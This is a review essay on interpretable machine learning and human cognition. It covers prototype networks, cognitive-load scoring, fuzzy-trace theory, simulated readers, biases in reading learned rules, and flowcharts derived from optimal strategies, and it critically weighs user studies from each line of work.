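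Correcting the model also becomes harder. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes a user study on a larger version of the problem with the Chinese house. The researchers added distracting patches to bird photographs and trained a ProtoPNet on them, so that some of its prototypes showed the patches instead of birds. They looked through all 1,509 prototypes and found 27 that users ought to remove. At five seconds each, checking them all would take about two hours. People can spot these errors without knowing anything about birds, but a prototype with the wrong species of sparrow would be far harder to find.

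A prototype may also respond to two different things, such as heads in some images and wings in others. Participants in the user study in *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) marked prototypes that seemed inconsistent and sorted the matching patches into two groups. The program then split these prototypes, and participants judged whether the new ones were more consistent. Splitting could make each prototype clearer, but every split adds another prototype.

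### Newer networks that share their parts

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of parts a person has to consider. It learns 1,024 part prototypes that all classes share, so one prototype for a wheel can serve for many kinds of vehicle. For any image, it uses at most 16 of them and assigns each location to exactly one. It learns the prototypes from the features of a large image network trained without labels, and leaves that network unchanged. On ImageNet it was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the original network. The loss of accuracy sometimes seen with ProtoPNet in 2018 is therefore no longer much of an argument against prototypes.

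To explain a prediction, the researchers remove one part at a time and measure how much the predicted class's score falls. The four most important parts account for 56% to 100% of the total fall.

Pardyl and colleagues showed 120 people prototypes from three methods and asked them to match each one to one of four regions in a new image. People were right 69% of the time with DisParQ, 60% with PIP-Net (an earlier prototype network) and 53% with CFM (which takes its concepts from a model trained on images and text). Guessing would give 25%. Participants also rated DisParQ's prototypes as the most consistent.

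This is good evidence that people can learn what the prototypes respond to, which was doubtful for ProtoTree. But participants didn't have to predict the network's answers or find its mistakes. The parts also don't contain everything the network uses. DisParQ stores a code for how each part looks in a particular image, such as the type of wheel, and without these codes accuracy drops by 12.2 percentage points. So a reader who knows that the network found a wheel and a door may still not know why it chose one car over another.

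### Tests with medical experts

The participants in most of these studies were not experts, and people may need to know the subject to notice a bad match. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist examined ProtoPNet's explanations for breast masses. She found 89% of them convincing when the network predicted a malignant mass, but only 50% sufficiently satisfying when it predicted a benign one. These figures reflect only one person's satisfaction, but the difference may arise because malignant masses have distinctive parts to point at, which benign ones mainly lack.

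*A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system* describes a study in which nine radiologists first judged breast ultrasound images without the model's help. They then saw the model's matched prototypes and its estimate of cancer risk, and could change their answers. Because the radiologists saw both at once, it is impossible to tell whether a change came from the prototypes or from the risk estimate. Separating the two effects would require showing the estimate first and the prototypes later.

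*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which ten sonographers estimated the age of a fetus from images in three stages, with a prototype-based model adapted for the task. The researchers measured the sonographers' accuracy, their trust in the model and whether they relied on it appropriately. Measuring appropriate reliance is better than asking whether an explanation is convincing, because an expert should follow a good prediction and ignore a bad one. The subtitle refers to "clinician variability in trust, reliance, and performance", and with ten participants such differences make it hard to say how prototypes affect clinicians in general.

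### Categories that overlap and nest

The classifiers described so far give every training example a single label, and most treat any two labels as equally different. But people know that a cat is more like a tiger than like a dog. Cui and colleagues' hierarchical fuzzy learning machine starts from this kind of knowledge. "Fuzzy" means that similarity is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Cui and colleagues draw on a third psychological account, which holds that people understand a concept through its relations to everything else they know.

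The method needs a table of similarities between classes, which can come from volunteers, experts' descriptions, a dictionary of word relations or a language model. Suppose the table has 0.4 for cats and tigers, 0.2 for cats and dogs, and 0.1 for tigers and dogs. The designer also sets two limits, say 0.5 and 0.8, to keep pairs from the same class apart from the rest. Arranged in order with 0 and 1, these numbers form the scale

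0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1

A neural network then learns to give each pair of images a similarity score between the value in the table and the next lower step on the scale. A cat and a tiger should get between 0.2 and 0.4, a cat and a dog between 0.1 and 0.2, and two cats between 0.8 and 1. If the network gives a cat and a tiger 0.55, the penalty is 0.15. The target is a range because no real cat is a perfect example of its kind.

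The table also produces nested groups. If we join all classes with a similarity of at least 0.4, cats and tigers form one group and dogs stay separate. If we lower the threshold to 0.2, dogs join them. Cui and colleagues prove that if the penalty is zero for every pair of training images, the network's groups of images include all the groups in the table. To classify a new image, the method selects the most typical training images of each class and chooses the class whose selected images have the highest total similarity to the new one, much as in exemplar theory.

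Knowledge about the classes made the method somewhat more accurate. On the bird photographs it was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 66.2% for an earlier version without this knowledge and 61.5% for a standard classifier on the same kind of network. On ImageNet the three figures were 76.2%, 76.0% and 75.6%.

Cui and colleagues also claim significant gains in interpretability. They trained their model on 100 handwritten digits and showed that its groups matched those in a table of similarities between digits. Ten volunteers had supplied the table, in which 6 and 9 were the most similar pair. This doesn't test whether people understand the model, because the volunteers did not have to predict how it would classify a digit or find its errors.

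The matching groups could even mislead someone about those errors, since seeing 6 and 9 grouped together might lead them to expect the model to confuse the two. A network trained on the digits had ranked the pairs differently before Cui and colleagues adjusted the similarities to follow the volunteers' order. The volunteers may have been thinking of a 9 as an upside-down 6, which doesn't help predict which upright digits a network will confuse.

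## Designing for the reader's memory and biases

Designers can also use psychology to learn what readers can take in, however the model works. For example, readers can think about only a few things at once, and they tend to remember what a number meant better than the number itself. They may also find a rule convincing for reasons unrelated to the evidence for it.

### How much a reader can hold in mind

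Working memory is what people can keep in mind while they think. One famous estimate puts its limit at seven items, give or take two. People get around this limit by learning schemas, which combine several items into one. For example, someone who knows what an average is can treat "average income" as a single item instead of keeping track of a sum and a division.

Cognitive load theory, which comes from research on teaching, deals with the demands that learning makes on working memory. Poor presentation adds unnecessary load, for instance when the key to a chart is on another page. The material also has its own load, which grows with the number of items the learner must consider together and shrinks the more the learner already knows.

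Lalor and Guo (2022), in *Measuring algorithmic interpretability*, turned the load of the material into a score for algorithms. They break an algorithm down into operations that the reader already knows, and for each operation they count

load = 1 + operations whose results it uses + conditions that apply to it

The algorithm's cognitive complexity score is the sum of e^load over all its operations, where load is the number of items to keep in mind and e is about 2.718. An operation therefore counts as about 2.7 times as hard with each extra item.

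Their example is a shop that wants to know its total revenue. The reader has to multiply the price of each item by the quantity sold (load 1) and add up the results (load 2, because the addition uses the multiplication). A reader who knows the dot product, which multiplies two lists item by item and adds the results, can treat this as one operation. If the shop counts only some of its items, each condition for including an item adds 1 to every load.

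| Revenue from | Score for a reader who knows addition and multiplication | Score for a reader who also knows the dot product |
|---|---|---|
| all items | e + e² = 10.1 | e = 2.7 |
| items priced above $10 | e² + e³ = 27.5 | e² = 7.4 |
| items priced above $10 with more than 100 sold | e³ + e⁴ = 74.7 | e³ = 20.1 |

Lalor and Guo suggest that regulators could use the score to set limits. For instance, a law might prohibit loan decision algorithms from exceeding a certain score for people with a high school education. Using the score would cost less than running a study with applicants, since a computer can calculate it.

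Lalor and Guo tried the score on two programs that recommend films. One, which starts from the average rating and adjusts it for the film and the viewer, scored 172 for readers with or without advanced mathematics. The other, which looks for viewers with similar tastes, scored 360 for readers with school mathematics and 259 for those who know how to work with vectors. Lalor and Guo take this as confirmation, because people generally consider the first program easier to understand. But they didn't test whether anyone understood either program, so they have shown only that the score matches the kind of intuition it was supposed to replace.

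The exponential is also a guess, as Lalor and Guo more or less admit when they say that other functions could replace it. The choice of function can change which algorithm counts as easier. One operation under three conditions scores 54.6, while seven separate operations, each under one condition, score 51.7 in total. If every extra item only doubled the difficulty, the scores would be 16 and 28, and the order would reverse.

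A bigger problem is that repeating an operation for every item on a list adds nothing to the score, so a weighted sum of three hundred facts about a borrower gets the same complexity score as a weighted sum of three. Anyone who understands how the short sum works also understands how the long one works, as Lalor and Guo could point out. But an applicant who wants to know what the lender will decide also needs to be able to do the sum, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see the weights predicted a two-feature model's output much better than an eight-feature model's.

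Small differences in size may not matter, though. Bin Rawshan and colleagues gave some of their 340 participants a tree with two or three levels, and others weights for three or six attributes. Size made no significant difference to how well people predicted or changed the network's answers. Perhaps even the larger versions were small enough to manage.

### Making load part of the training

Once designers can measure load, they can train a model to keep it low. The loan rule's formula adds a penalty to the rule's error for each question, but it can penalise something else that readers find hard. Lalor and Guo mention work by Ashraf Abdul and colleagues (2020), who counted the "visual chunks" in line charts of a model, roughly the separate pieces a reader has to take in.

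Suppose a chart shows how the risk of default changes with age, and each straight stretch of the line counts as one chunk. Predictions from a line with nine stretches are wrong for 11% of past loans, compared with 11.8% for a smoother line with three. If the computer adds a penalty of 0.2 percentage points for each chunk, the totals are 11 + 1.8 = 12.8 and 11.8 + 0.6 = 12.4, so it selects the smoother line.

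A penalty like this still relies on someone's idea of what readers find hard. In 2018 Isaac Lage and colleagues used readers' responses instead. They had people work out the outputs of different models, measured how long this took, and let the times influence which model was chosen. The method uses Bayes' rule:

P(model | data) ∝ P(data | model) × P(model)

The first term on the right measures how well the model fits the data. The second is the prior, a preference among models set before anyone looks at the fit. Statisticians often use it to favour short models, but Lage and colleagues used it to favour models that people can work through quickly. If one loan rule fits the records twice as well as another, but the second has three times the prior based on people's response times, the second scores higher by three to two. The higher-scoring rule could even be the longer one, if people found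 it faster to use.

In separate experiments, Lage and colleagues varied the explanations. Longer explanations put more strain on readers, and newly defined terms affected their performance more than repeated terms did. A designer who counts only lines or questions would therefore miss part of the difficulty. A loan rule that defines "stable borrower" and then uses the term three times may be shorter than one without the definition, but harder to read.

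Choosing models by response time involves actual readers, but every candidate needs its own test, so the method is practical only for a few models that are already accurate. The designer would also have to check that readers' fast answers are correct.

### What a number means and what it says

A lender could reduce the load further by leaving out the numbers. Broniatowski bases his advice on fuzzy-trace theory, in which people store several versions of a piece of information at the same time. One is verbatim, with the exact words or numbers. The others are gists, which capture what the information means to the person and vary in precision. People tend to rely on gist when they decide.

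Our applicant might remember that the second lender's network estimated her risk of default at 31%. She might also remember that her risk was higher than the lender allows, or just that the lender considers her risky. Broniatowski's example is someone who wants to go to the beach and has a detailed hourly rainfall forecast. The decision depends on whether there is essentially no chance of rain or some chance.

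He concludes that a system should give people no more detail than they need for an important decision, and should relate that detail to its purpose. This is sensible advice, but it lets the designer choose the gist. A 31% risk of default is also a 69% chance of repayment, so the lender could truthfully call the applicant risky or say that she will probably repay. A gist also leaves out how close a decision was. Applicants with risks of 26% and 60% are both above the limit of 25%, but the first might get a loan by asking for slightly less. Giving the number next to its meaning ("31%, and our limit is 25%") would avoid most of these problems, though it would add one more item to read.

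People also differ in how much detail they can use. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people who are good with numbers are more able to work with exact figures, and people who enjoy effortful thinking are more willing to. Broniatowski says that experts in a subject prefer to rely on meaning, so they don't necessarily want more detail. But they can find meaning in details where others can't. A meteorologist might look at the coefficients of a forecasting model and recognise an approaching cold front.

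*The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) reports a small test of these ideas. Data scientists and experts in subjects such as botany and counter-terrorism tried systems that build machine learning models automatically. They then rated, among other things, whether the results made sense to them and whether they could tell how the system produced its predictions. The two kinds of rating were statistically distinct, which fits Broniatowski's view that interpreting an output and explaining it are separate abilities.

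Participants also took tests of their mathematical ability and their tendency to question a first impression. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Participants who did well on these tests were more likely to say that the system's results made sense. Self-rated expertise in data science and a liking for effortful thinking made no detectable difference, although the researchers had expected both to matter.

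This analysis included only 38 of the 86 people recruited, so it could easily have missed an effect of expertise. The outcome was also a rating, and people who are good at mathematics may simply be more confident that they understand a table of results. If the finding is correct, it suggests that users of the systems had to work out for themselves what the numbers meant.

### Simulating the reader

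Designers could test more explanations if they had a program that simulated how people read them. CoXAM, a computer model that Bin Rawshan and colleagues based on their student interviews, is meant to do this. The students used seven strategies, three for predicting the network's answer and four for changing it.

| Task | Explanation | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the answer | Weights | Multiply values by weights roughly and add up the results |
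| Predict the answer | Weights | Judge which way the high and low values push, without doing the sum |
| Predict the answer | Tree | Follow the questions from the top |
| Change the answer | Weights | Calculate how far one value must move |
| Change the answer | Weights | Move an influential value until the balance seems to tip |
| Change the answer | Tree | Move a value past the threshold in one of the questions |
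| Change the answer | Either | Repeat a change from an earlier case |

One student, for example, needed to lower a mushroom's total by 290 and saw that each unit of height contributed 90. He divided 290 by 90 and concluded that he should reduce the height by a little over 3.

CoXAM has a memory, based on an established psychological theory, in which each fact has a strength:

strength = ln(sum of 1/√t over all past uses) − mismatches + noise

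Here t is the number of seconds since each use, and a mismatch is a way the fact differs from what the reader is trying to remember. The program retrieves the strongest fact, or nothing if even the strongest is too weak.

This can explain why students confused thresholds in the wine tree, which asked about alcohol twice. Suppose a reader needs the lower threshold, 9.8, and last saw it 25 seconds ago. The memory's strength is ln(0.2) = −1.6. The reader saw the other threshold, 11, both 25 seconds ago and 4 seconds ago, which gives ln(0.2 + 0.5) = −0.4. Because 11 belongs to a different question, it loses 1 for the mismatch, but the resulting −1.4 is still stronger than −1.6. The reader therefore remembers 11 and may take the wrong branch.

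CoXAM chooses among the strategies by

value = chance of success − γ × expected time

where γ is how much the reader minds spending another second. In the wine trials where people saw both kinds of explanation, CoXAM expected to need 9.1 seconds to follow the tree and 11.1 seconds to judge the weights. Suppose the tree gives the right answer 73% of the time and the weights 75%. If each second costs two percentage points, the values are 73 − 18.2 = 54.8 and 75 − 22.2 = 52.8, so the program follows the tree. CoXAM did prefer the tree in these trials, although judging the weights was slightly more accurate.

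Bin Rawshan and colleagues then fitted CoXAM to each of the 340 people in their main study. Across 12 combinations of dataset, explanation and test condition, its accuracy at predicting the network's answers correlated at 0.91 with people's accuracy, and the two typically differed by less than two percentage points. It matched people less closely on the task of changing the network's answer, with a correlation of 0.72 and a typical difference of 5.5 points.

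These are averages over groups, and CoXAM is much worse at predicting what one person will do. Its fit to people's individual predictions implies that it typically gave a probability of about 60% to a participant's actual answer, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For the choice of which of six attributes to change, the figure is between 27% and 41%, compared with 17% for a random choice. The researchers also adjusted three settings for each person using the same trials on which they judged the fit, so the results show that CoXAM can describe these people, but not how well it would predict new readers or a new kind of explanation.

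CoXAM offers an explanation of why changing an answer is so hard. People who saw the wine tree managed it only 27% of the time, compared with 44% for those who saw the weights. According to the fitted model, people with a tree often didn't use it, and in about 43% of trials they repeated an earlier change. That strategy was fast but the least successful. Nobody asked the 340 participants what they were doing, so their strategies are inferred from their answers.

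Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest using CoXAM to choose how many attributes to show, by adding them one at a time until the simulated reader stops improving. They say the designer should then test the result on people. This method would rule out bad explanations with little effort, if real readers use the same strategies as the students.

### Why an extra condition can make a rule more convincing

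CoXAM assumes that readers want the right answer and are short of time and memory. But people can easily read a short rule and still misjudge how much evidence supports it. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) covers twenty psychological effects that could influence how people read rules learned from data.

Programs that learn such rules usually report two numbers for each. The confidence is the share of matching cases for which the rule is right, and the support is the share of all cases that match the rule and for which it is right. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 loans and a program finds these rules:

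- If the borrower has missed a payment, the borrower will default. (100 borrowers match, and 60 of them defaulted.)
- If the borrower has missed a payment and gambles online, the borrower will default. (10 borrowers match, and 6 of them defaulted.)

Both rules have 60% confidence, but the short rule has 6% support and the long one 0.6%. With 60 defaults out of 100, the true rate for such borrowers is probably between 50% and 69%. With 6 out of 10, it could be anywhere from 31% to 83%. The records give no reason to think that gambling makes any difference. Many people would probably still find the long rule more convincing, because someone who misses payments and gambles sounds like a person who defaults.

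People who use the representativeness heuristic judge how likely something is by how well it fits a mental picture. In the best-known demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who studied philosophy and cares about discrimination and social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second description, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

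Unlike the extra detail in the Linda problem, an extra condition in a loan rule can make the prediction more accurate. The Linda detail is part of what people have to judge, so it cannot raise the probability, whereas the loan condition is part of the rule's "if". Preferring a longer rule is therefore a mistake only when the evidence for it is no better. If 9 of the 10 gamblers had defaulted, for example, the longer rule would have had a confidence of 90%, and a reader could reasonably have preferred it for those borrowers.

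Readers may also misunderstand "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites both groups, not just the colleagues who are friends. Kliegr and colleagues cite experiments in which about a quarter of participants read "and" this way in the Linda problem. If 30 borrowers gamble online, a reader who makes this mistake would think the longer loan rule covers the 120 people in either group (100 + 30 − 10), when it covers only the 10 in both. Each further condition would then seem to widen the rule.

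People can also misjudge how often all of a rule's conditions are true together. If two independent conditions are each true of 80% of borrowers, both are true of 64%, and a third such condition lowers this to 51%. People who average the probabilities instead of multiplying them get 80% every time, so they don't notice how quickly a rule's coverage shrinks as conditions are added.

Some biases work against long rules. Adding a condition that seems only weakly related to the outcome can make the whole rule less convincing. If a lender added "and owns a bicycle" to a rule, readers would probably doubt it, even if the records supported the condition. People also tend to give the most weight to what comes first and to conditions with negative words, so a rule's order and wording can matter as much as its length.

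Kliegr and colleagues suggest a remedy for each of the biases, and the best supported is to replace percentages with counts. "6 of the 10 borrowers who matched" makes it obvious how few cases there are, while "confidence 60%, support 0.6%" does not. The standard terms are confusing even in their own example, which gives the support of a rule about films as 100, the number of films that match its conditions. By their definition, it should be 80, the number of those films that the rule also gets right.

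Other remedies are weaker. Training in logic reduces the mistake in the Linda problem but doesn't eliminate it. In one study, paying people for correct answers lowered the share who made the mistake from 58% to 33%, which suggests that some people hadn't thought very hard. Lenders have money at stake too, so they might do better than volunteers. Kliegr and colleagues did no experiments for the review and say that their conclusions need testing on people who read machine learning models.

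### Do people prefer longer rules?

*Cognitive biases and interpretability of inductively learnt rules* (Kliegr, 2018) describes experiments that test some of these predictions. Kliegr and his colleagues generated 158 pairs of rules about traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, films and mushrooms. For each pair, online workers from the US, Canada and the UK said which rule was more plausible and whether their preference was strong or weak. They could also say that they had no preference.

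In one pair of rules, the shorter was that a mushroom with a foul odour is poisonous. The other had five conditions: a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring, and a silky stalk below the ring. The researchers wanted to know whether people prefer longer rules, whether they do so because they misread "and", and whether they pay attention to confidence but ignore support.

The published results, based on about 3,000 judgments, showed no strong preference for short rules and a weak preference for longer ones in some of the subjects. This effect is weaker than the Linda problem would suggest, but it is still evidence against the assumption, made by many designers of rule-learning programs, that people will always like the shortest rule best.

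However, people can find a rule plausible without having understood it correctly, as Kliegr and his co-authors accept in their review. A lender that wanted applicants to accept its refusals could add conditions to its rule that sound relevant but don't affect its decisions. The rule would be more persuasive, but applicants would find it harder to work out what they had to change.

### Practitioners who did worse with the tools

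In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tested 119 data scientists, engineers and researchers who had worked with machine learning for more than three years on average. The participants explored census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, then answered five multiple-choice questions, such as what the model would predict for a certain person and why.

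Two groups received charts showing how each fact affected the predictions. Two other groups received interactive tools from Microsoft or Google, which offer similar charts and let users edit a person's details to see how the prediction changes. The remaining 25 people had an ordinary programming notebook and had to write code for most of the charts they wanted.

| Group | Minutes on the questions | Correct answers | Effort, from 1 to 7 |
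|---|---|---|---|
| No interpretability tool | 19.7 | 59% | 4.2 |
| Charts (two groups) | 3.9 and 4.6 | 44% and 42% | 3.3 and 3.5 |
| Interactive tools (two groups) | 3.3 and 4.6 | 41% and 42% | 4.5 and 4.7 |

People with tools spent about a fifth as much time as people without them and scored roughly 17 percentage points lower, which is about two correct answers out of five instead of three. More experience with machine learning did not make people more careful.

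Kaur and colleagues explain this by bounded rationality. Simon argued that people rarely look for the best option and usually take the first one that is good enough, which he called satisficing. A chart makes it easy to find an answer that looks good enough. For example, participants had to say what the model would predict for a certain person. The chart had one large negative bar for the model's starting value, and smaller positive bars that together outweighed it. One of the wrong answers was that the person earned less than $50,000 because of the large negative bar. Participants with charts said that what they saw agreed with common sense, and many didn't check further.

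The researchers had expected the interactive tools to make people think harder. Users did report more effort, but it went into finding their way around the tools. One complained of "a ton of colors + words + toggles". In terms of cognitive load theory, most of their effort went into the presentation, which left less for understanding the model.

There is another possible reading, because two of the five options for each question counted as correct. Someone who clicked at random would have scored 40%, and the groups with tools scored between 41% and 44%. The counts that Kaur and colleagues report work out as follows:

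| Type of answer | Expected from guessing | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, by careful reasoning | 20% | 55% | 25% |
| Correct, by a common shortcut | 20% | 4% | 17% |
| Wrong but plausible | 40% | 35% | 43% |
| Wrong and implausible | 20% | 6% | 15% |

People with tools chose plausible wrong answers only slightly more often than they would have by guessing. Some may have hardly looked at the charts, especially since everyone received the same $25 gift card regardless of how they did. But guessing can't be the whole explanation, because Kaur and colleagues found that the plausible wrong answers were mainly the ones the charts made look obvious. Most likely, some people read the charts too quickly and others barely read them.

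The questions may also have been harder for people with charts. The researchers wrote one wrong answer for each question to tempt someone who only glanced at a chart, and people without tools saw fewer charts. For the question about a single person's prediction, people without tools saw the chart only if they asked for a hint. The difference might have been smaller without these tempting answers, although practitioners do encounter misleading charts at work.

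People in different groups may also have dropped out of the study at different rates. Working without tools was supposed to be the hardest condition, and the researchers added hints so that people wouldn't give up. If some of the less motivated participants gave up anyway, those who remained would have been more careful than the average person with a tool. The final groups were about the same size, but this doesn't show how many people started in each.

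Kaur and colleagues also found that people who were less confident, and more suspicious of errors in the data, gave more correct answers. They suggest that designers might deliberately make tools a little less smooth to use. But the people without tools were less confident and more accurate than the rest, so the correlation could come entirely from the difference between the groups, and it doesn't show that making someone less confident would improve their answers.

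The result is still a reason not to judge a design by how fast or easy people find it. The charts would have looked like a great success by Lage and colleagues' measure, response time. Making people work harder isn't enough either, since users of the interactive tools reported at least as much effort as people without tools and did no better than those with charts. The people without tools more often read the documentation and wrote code, so they had to decide what they wanted to know before they saw a chart. Something similar may have happened in the apartment-price experiments, where showing the weights did no harm to people who had first made their own estimates.

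## Decision theory as the framework of a model

The practitioners who did worse with charts had mostly settled for an answer that looked good enough. Settling early can be sensible because thinking takes time, and decision theory can be used to calculate when more thinking is worthwhile. Some researchers have used such calculations to find good strategies, which they turned into flowcharts for people to follow. Others use decision theory to describe how people actually choose. They start with a formula short enough to read and use an opaque model to find out what the formula misses.

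### When is it worth thinking longer?

Standard decision theory assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is. It recommends the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theory doesn't count the effort of working this out. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) reviews a newer theory called resource rationality, in which people choose as well as they can given the effort that thinking takes. Resource rationality puts Simon's idea of bounded rationality in a form that a computer can calculate.

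The central quantity is the value of computation, where a "computation" is one more step of thinking or of looking something up:

value of computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost

Suppose our lender would earn 1,800 if the applicant repays and lose 9,000 if she defaults. At a 20% risk of default, the loan would bring in 0.8 × 1,800 − 0.2 × 9,000 = −360 on average, so the lender refuses and earns nothing. But it could first phone her employer, which costs 50. There is a 50% chance that the employer confirms a long record of service, which would lower her risk to 10% and make the loan worth 0.9 × 1,800 − 0.1 × 9,000 = 720. Otherwise her risk rises to 30% and the lender still refuses. The call therefore raises the lender's average earnings by 0.5 × 720 = 360 before its cost, and its value after the cost is 360 − 50 = 310.

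The call is worth making only because it could change the decision. If it could only move her estimated risk to 18% or 22%, the lender would refuse either way, and the value of the call would be −50. The full definition also includes the value and costs of later steps that the call makes possible, such as asking for payslips if the call is unclear.

### Turning the best strategy into a flowchart

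*Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) applies this to a game in which a monkey climbs a tree. The tree has six paths of three steps each, and each of its 12 places hides a gain or a loss. The player can reveal as many places as they like, for $1 each, before sending the monkey up one path. In one version, the first step is worth −4, −2, 2 or 4 dollars, the second −8, −4, 4 or 8, and the last −48, −24, 24 or 48, with each value equally likely.

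Before any clicks, every path is worth 0 on average. A click on a place at the top has a one in four chance of showing 48 and a one in four chance of showing 24. If it shows a loss, the player can take another path, which is still worth 0 on average. The expected improvement is 48/4 + 24/4 = 18, and a click costs a dollar, so a single click at the top is worth 17. A click on a first step is worth only 4/4 + 2/4 − 1 = 0.5. Once the player has found a 48, another click at the top can't reveal anything better and would waste a dollar.

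A complete strategy has to account for whole sequences of clicks, and there are more than 16 million possible states of knowledge. Skirzyński and colleagues used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the game, to find the best click in each state. This gives an optimal strategy, but no person could use it in that form.

Their program, AI-Interpret, looks for a short description of what the strategy does. It starts with records of 64 games in which the optimal strategy chose the clicks, and describes each click in a logical language of 14,206 true-or-false statements. One of these is that the place is on the highest level among those still hidden. The program then searches for a formula that joins a few statements with "and" and "or" and is true of the strategy's clicks but false of worse ones. When used as a strategy in 100,000 simulated games, the formula must also earn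 at least about 70% of what the original earns.

Often no short formula fits every click. AI-Interpret therefore sorts similar clicks into groups, and after each failed search it drops the group that is hardest to describe for its size and tries again. On 12 test problems, it found an acceptable formula in every run, compared with 27% of runs for a method that had to describe all the clicks and 38% for one that dropped clicks at random.

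The researchers then translated the formulas by hand into questions such as "Was the previously observed value a 48?", which they reworded after comments from pilot participants. Making the strategy readable therefore still involved some human work.

In the flowchart for the version described above, the player clicks on places at the top until a 48 appears, then moves. This earns 39.17 dollars per game, 98% of the optimal strategy's 39.97. In a second version, where the largest rewards are on the first step, the player reveals all three first steps and then moves, which earns 94% of the optimum. The third version has rewards of the same size at every step and needs a more complicated flowchart. That flowchart earns 7.03 dollars, a quarter less than the optimal strategy's 9.33, although Skirzyński and colleagues write that it performs "almost as well".

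Because AI-Interpret drops some of the clicks, a flowchart would be an incomplete explanation of the optimal strategy. Rudin sees the same weakness in explanations added to black boxes. It matters less here because the player makes decisions by following the flowchart rather than the optimal strategy, and can see all of it.

### What people did with the flowcharts

In the first three experiments, one group played with a flowchart and another without. In the fourth, the group without a flowchart received feedback after each game. The table gives medians. A player's score is the expected value of the best path they had found, minus what they paid for clicks.

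| Game | People analysed | Clicks that agreed with the flowchart | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest rewards at the end | 157 | 46.6% without, 74.1% with | 33.25 without, 36.80 with |
| Largest rewards at the start | 146 | 44.7% without, 65.7% with | 22.85 without, 24.45 with (not significant) |
| Same size throughout | 119 | 33.5% without, 54.0% with | 4.00 without, 6.20 with |
| All three, compared with feedback | 440 | 34.9% with feedback, 49.8% with flowchart | 14.25 with feedback, 20.10 with flowchart |

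Skirzyński and colleagues treat agreement with the flowchart as a measure of understanding. But they told the group with the flowchart to follow it and paid them for doing so, while the other group earned more for a higher score. Some difference in agreement was therefore almost guaranteed. The scores are better evidence, since people with a flowchart scored higher in two of the three games even though their bonus didn't depend on their score.

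Even with this incentive, many people didn't follow the flowcharts closely. In the first game, 48% of those with a flowchart agreed with it on more than 80% of their clicks. In the third, only 25% did, after training that lengthened the experiment to an average of 51 minutes. The analysis of that game left out the 30 people who had needed four or more attempts at a quiz. Most people can probably use simple flowcharts, but the more complicated one was hard even for those who had passed the quizzes.

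The comparison with feedback was a little unfair. Players who got feedback learned whether their first move was on the best path, and they had to wait after a wrong move. They didn't learn whether they had clicked on sensible places, which is what the flowchart covered. A player who had searched well could still learn that another path would have been better.

In the experiments, people could use a strategy that went against their intuition, as long as it was short. People tend to look at immediate rewards first, which is a poor strategy when the largest rewards come last. The flowchart helped most in the game where they did, and hardly at all in the game where people's habit was already right. But nobody asked participants why the strategy worked or what they would do if the rewards changed. A person can follow the instruction "click at the top until you find a 48" without knowing that it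 depends on where the large rewards are.

### Using a network to correct a readable theory

Expected utility can also describe how people choose, if their chance of picking a gamble rises with

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

where each p is the probability of an outcome x, and u(x) is how much the person values it. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory replaces each probability with a weight, because people tend to give rare events too much importance, and treats losses differently from gains.

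Theories like these are short, but neural networks predict people's choices better when given enough data. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 competition in which entrants used data on 90 pairs of gambles to predict people's choices in other pairs. Models by psychologists and economists generally beat standard machine learning. When researchers later collected choices between more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained network beat every existing theory. A mixture of the classic theories did equally well with less data. But as Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths explain in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, another neural network sets the weight of each theory for each pair of gambles, so the mixture is only partly readable.

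In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) kept their theory readable and used a neural network only to find the theory's mistakes. Their data came from the Moral Machine, an online game in which players decide whether a self-driving car that can't avoid an accident should stay in its lane or swerve, and so who dies. The researchers used 12.5 million decisions in which the car was empty and two groups of pedestrians were at risk.

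Their theory adds up the utilities of everyone on each side. If the totals are v(left) and v(right), the chance that a player saves the left side is

e^v(left) / (e^v(left) + e^v(right))

They tried several versions of the theory and tested each on a fifth of the data that they had held back.

| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Every person and animal counts equally | 57.1% |
| All people count equally, and so do all animals | 63.0% |
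| Each of 20 types, such as girl, doctor or dog, has its own utility | 73.2% |
| The same, with penalties for having to swerve and for crossing illegally | 76.3% |
| The same, with six further features | 77.1% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

To find the missing features, they looked for dilemmas that the network predicted much better than the fourth model. In one, the car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and a cat is crossing legally in the other lane. The model predicted that 41% of players would save the woman, because saving her means swerving and she is breaking the law. In fact 78% did, and the network predicted 80%. Similar dilemmas showed the same gap, so the researchers added a feature for choices between people and animals.

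The formula shows how much this feature must add. A prediction of 41% means that the woman's side scores 0.36 less than the cat's, since e^−0.36 / (e^−0.36 + 1) = 0.41. To get 78%, her side must score 1.26 more than the cat's. The new feature would have to add about 1.6 for this dilemma alone, but the researchers fitted one value to all the dilemmas.

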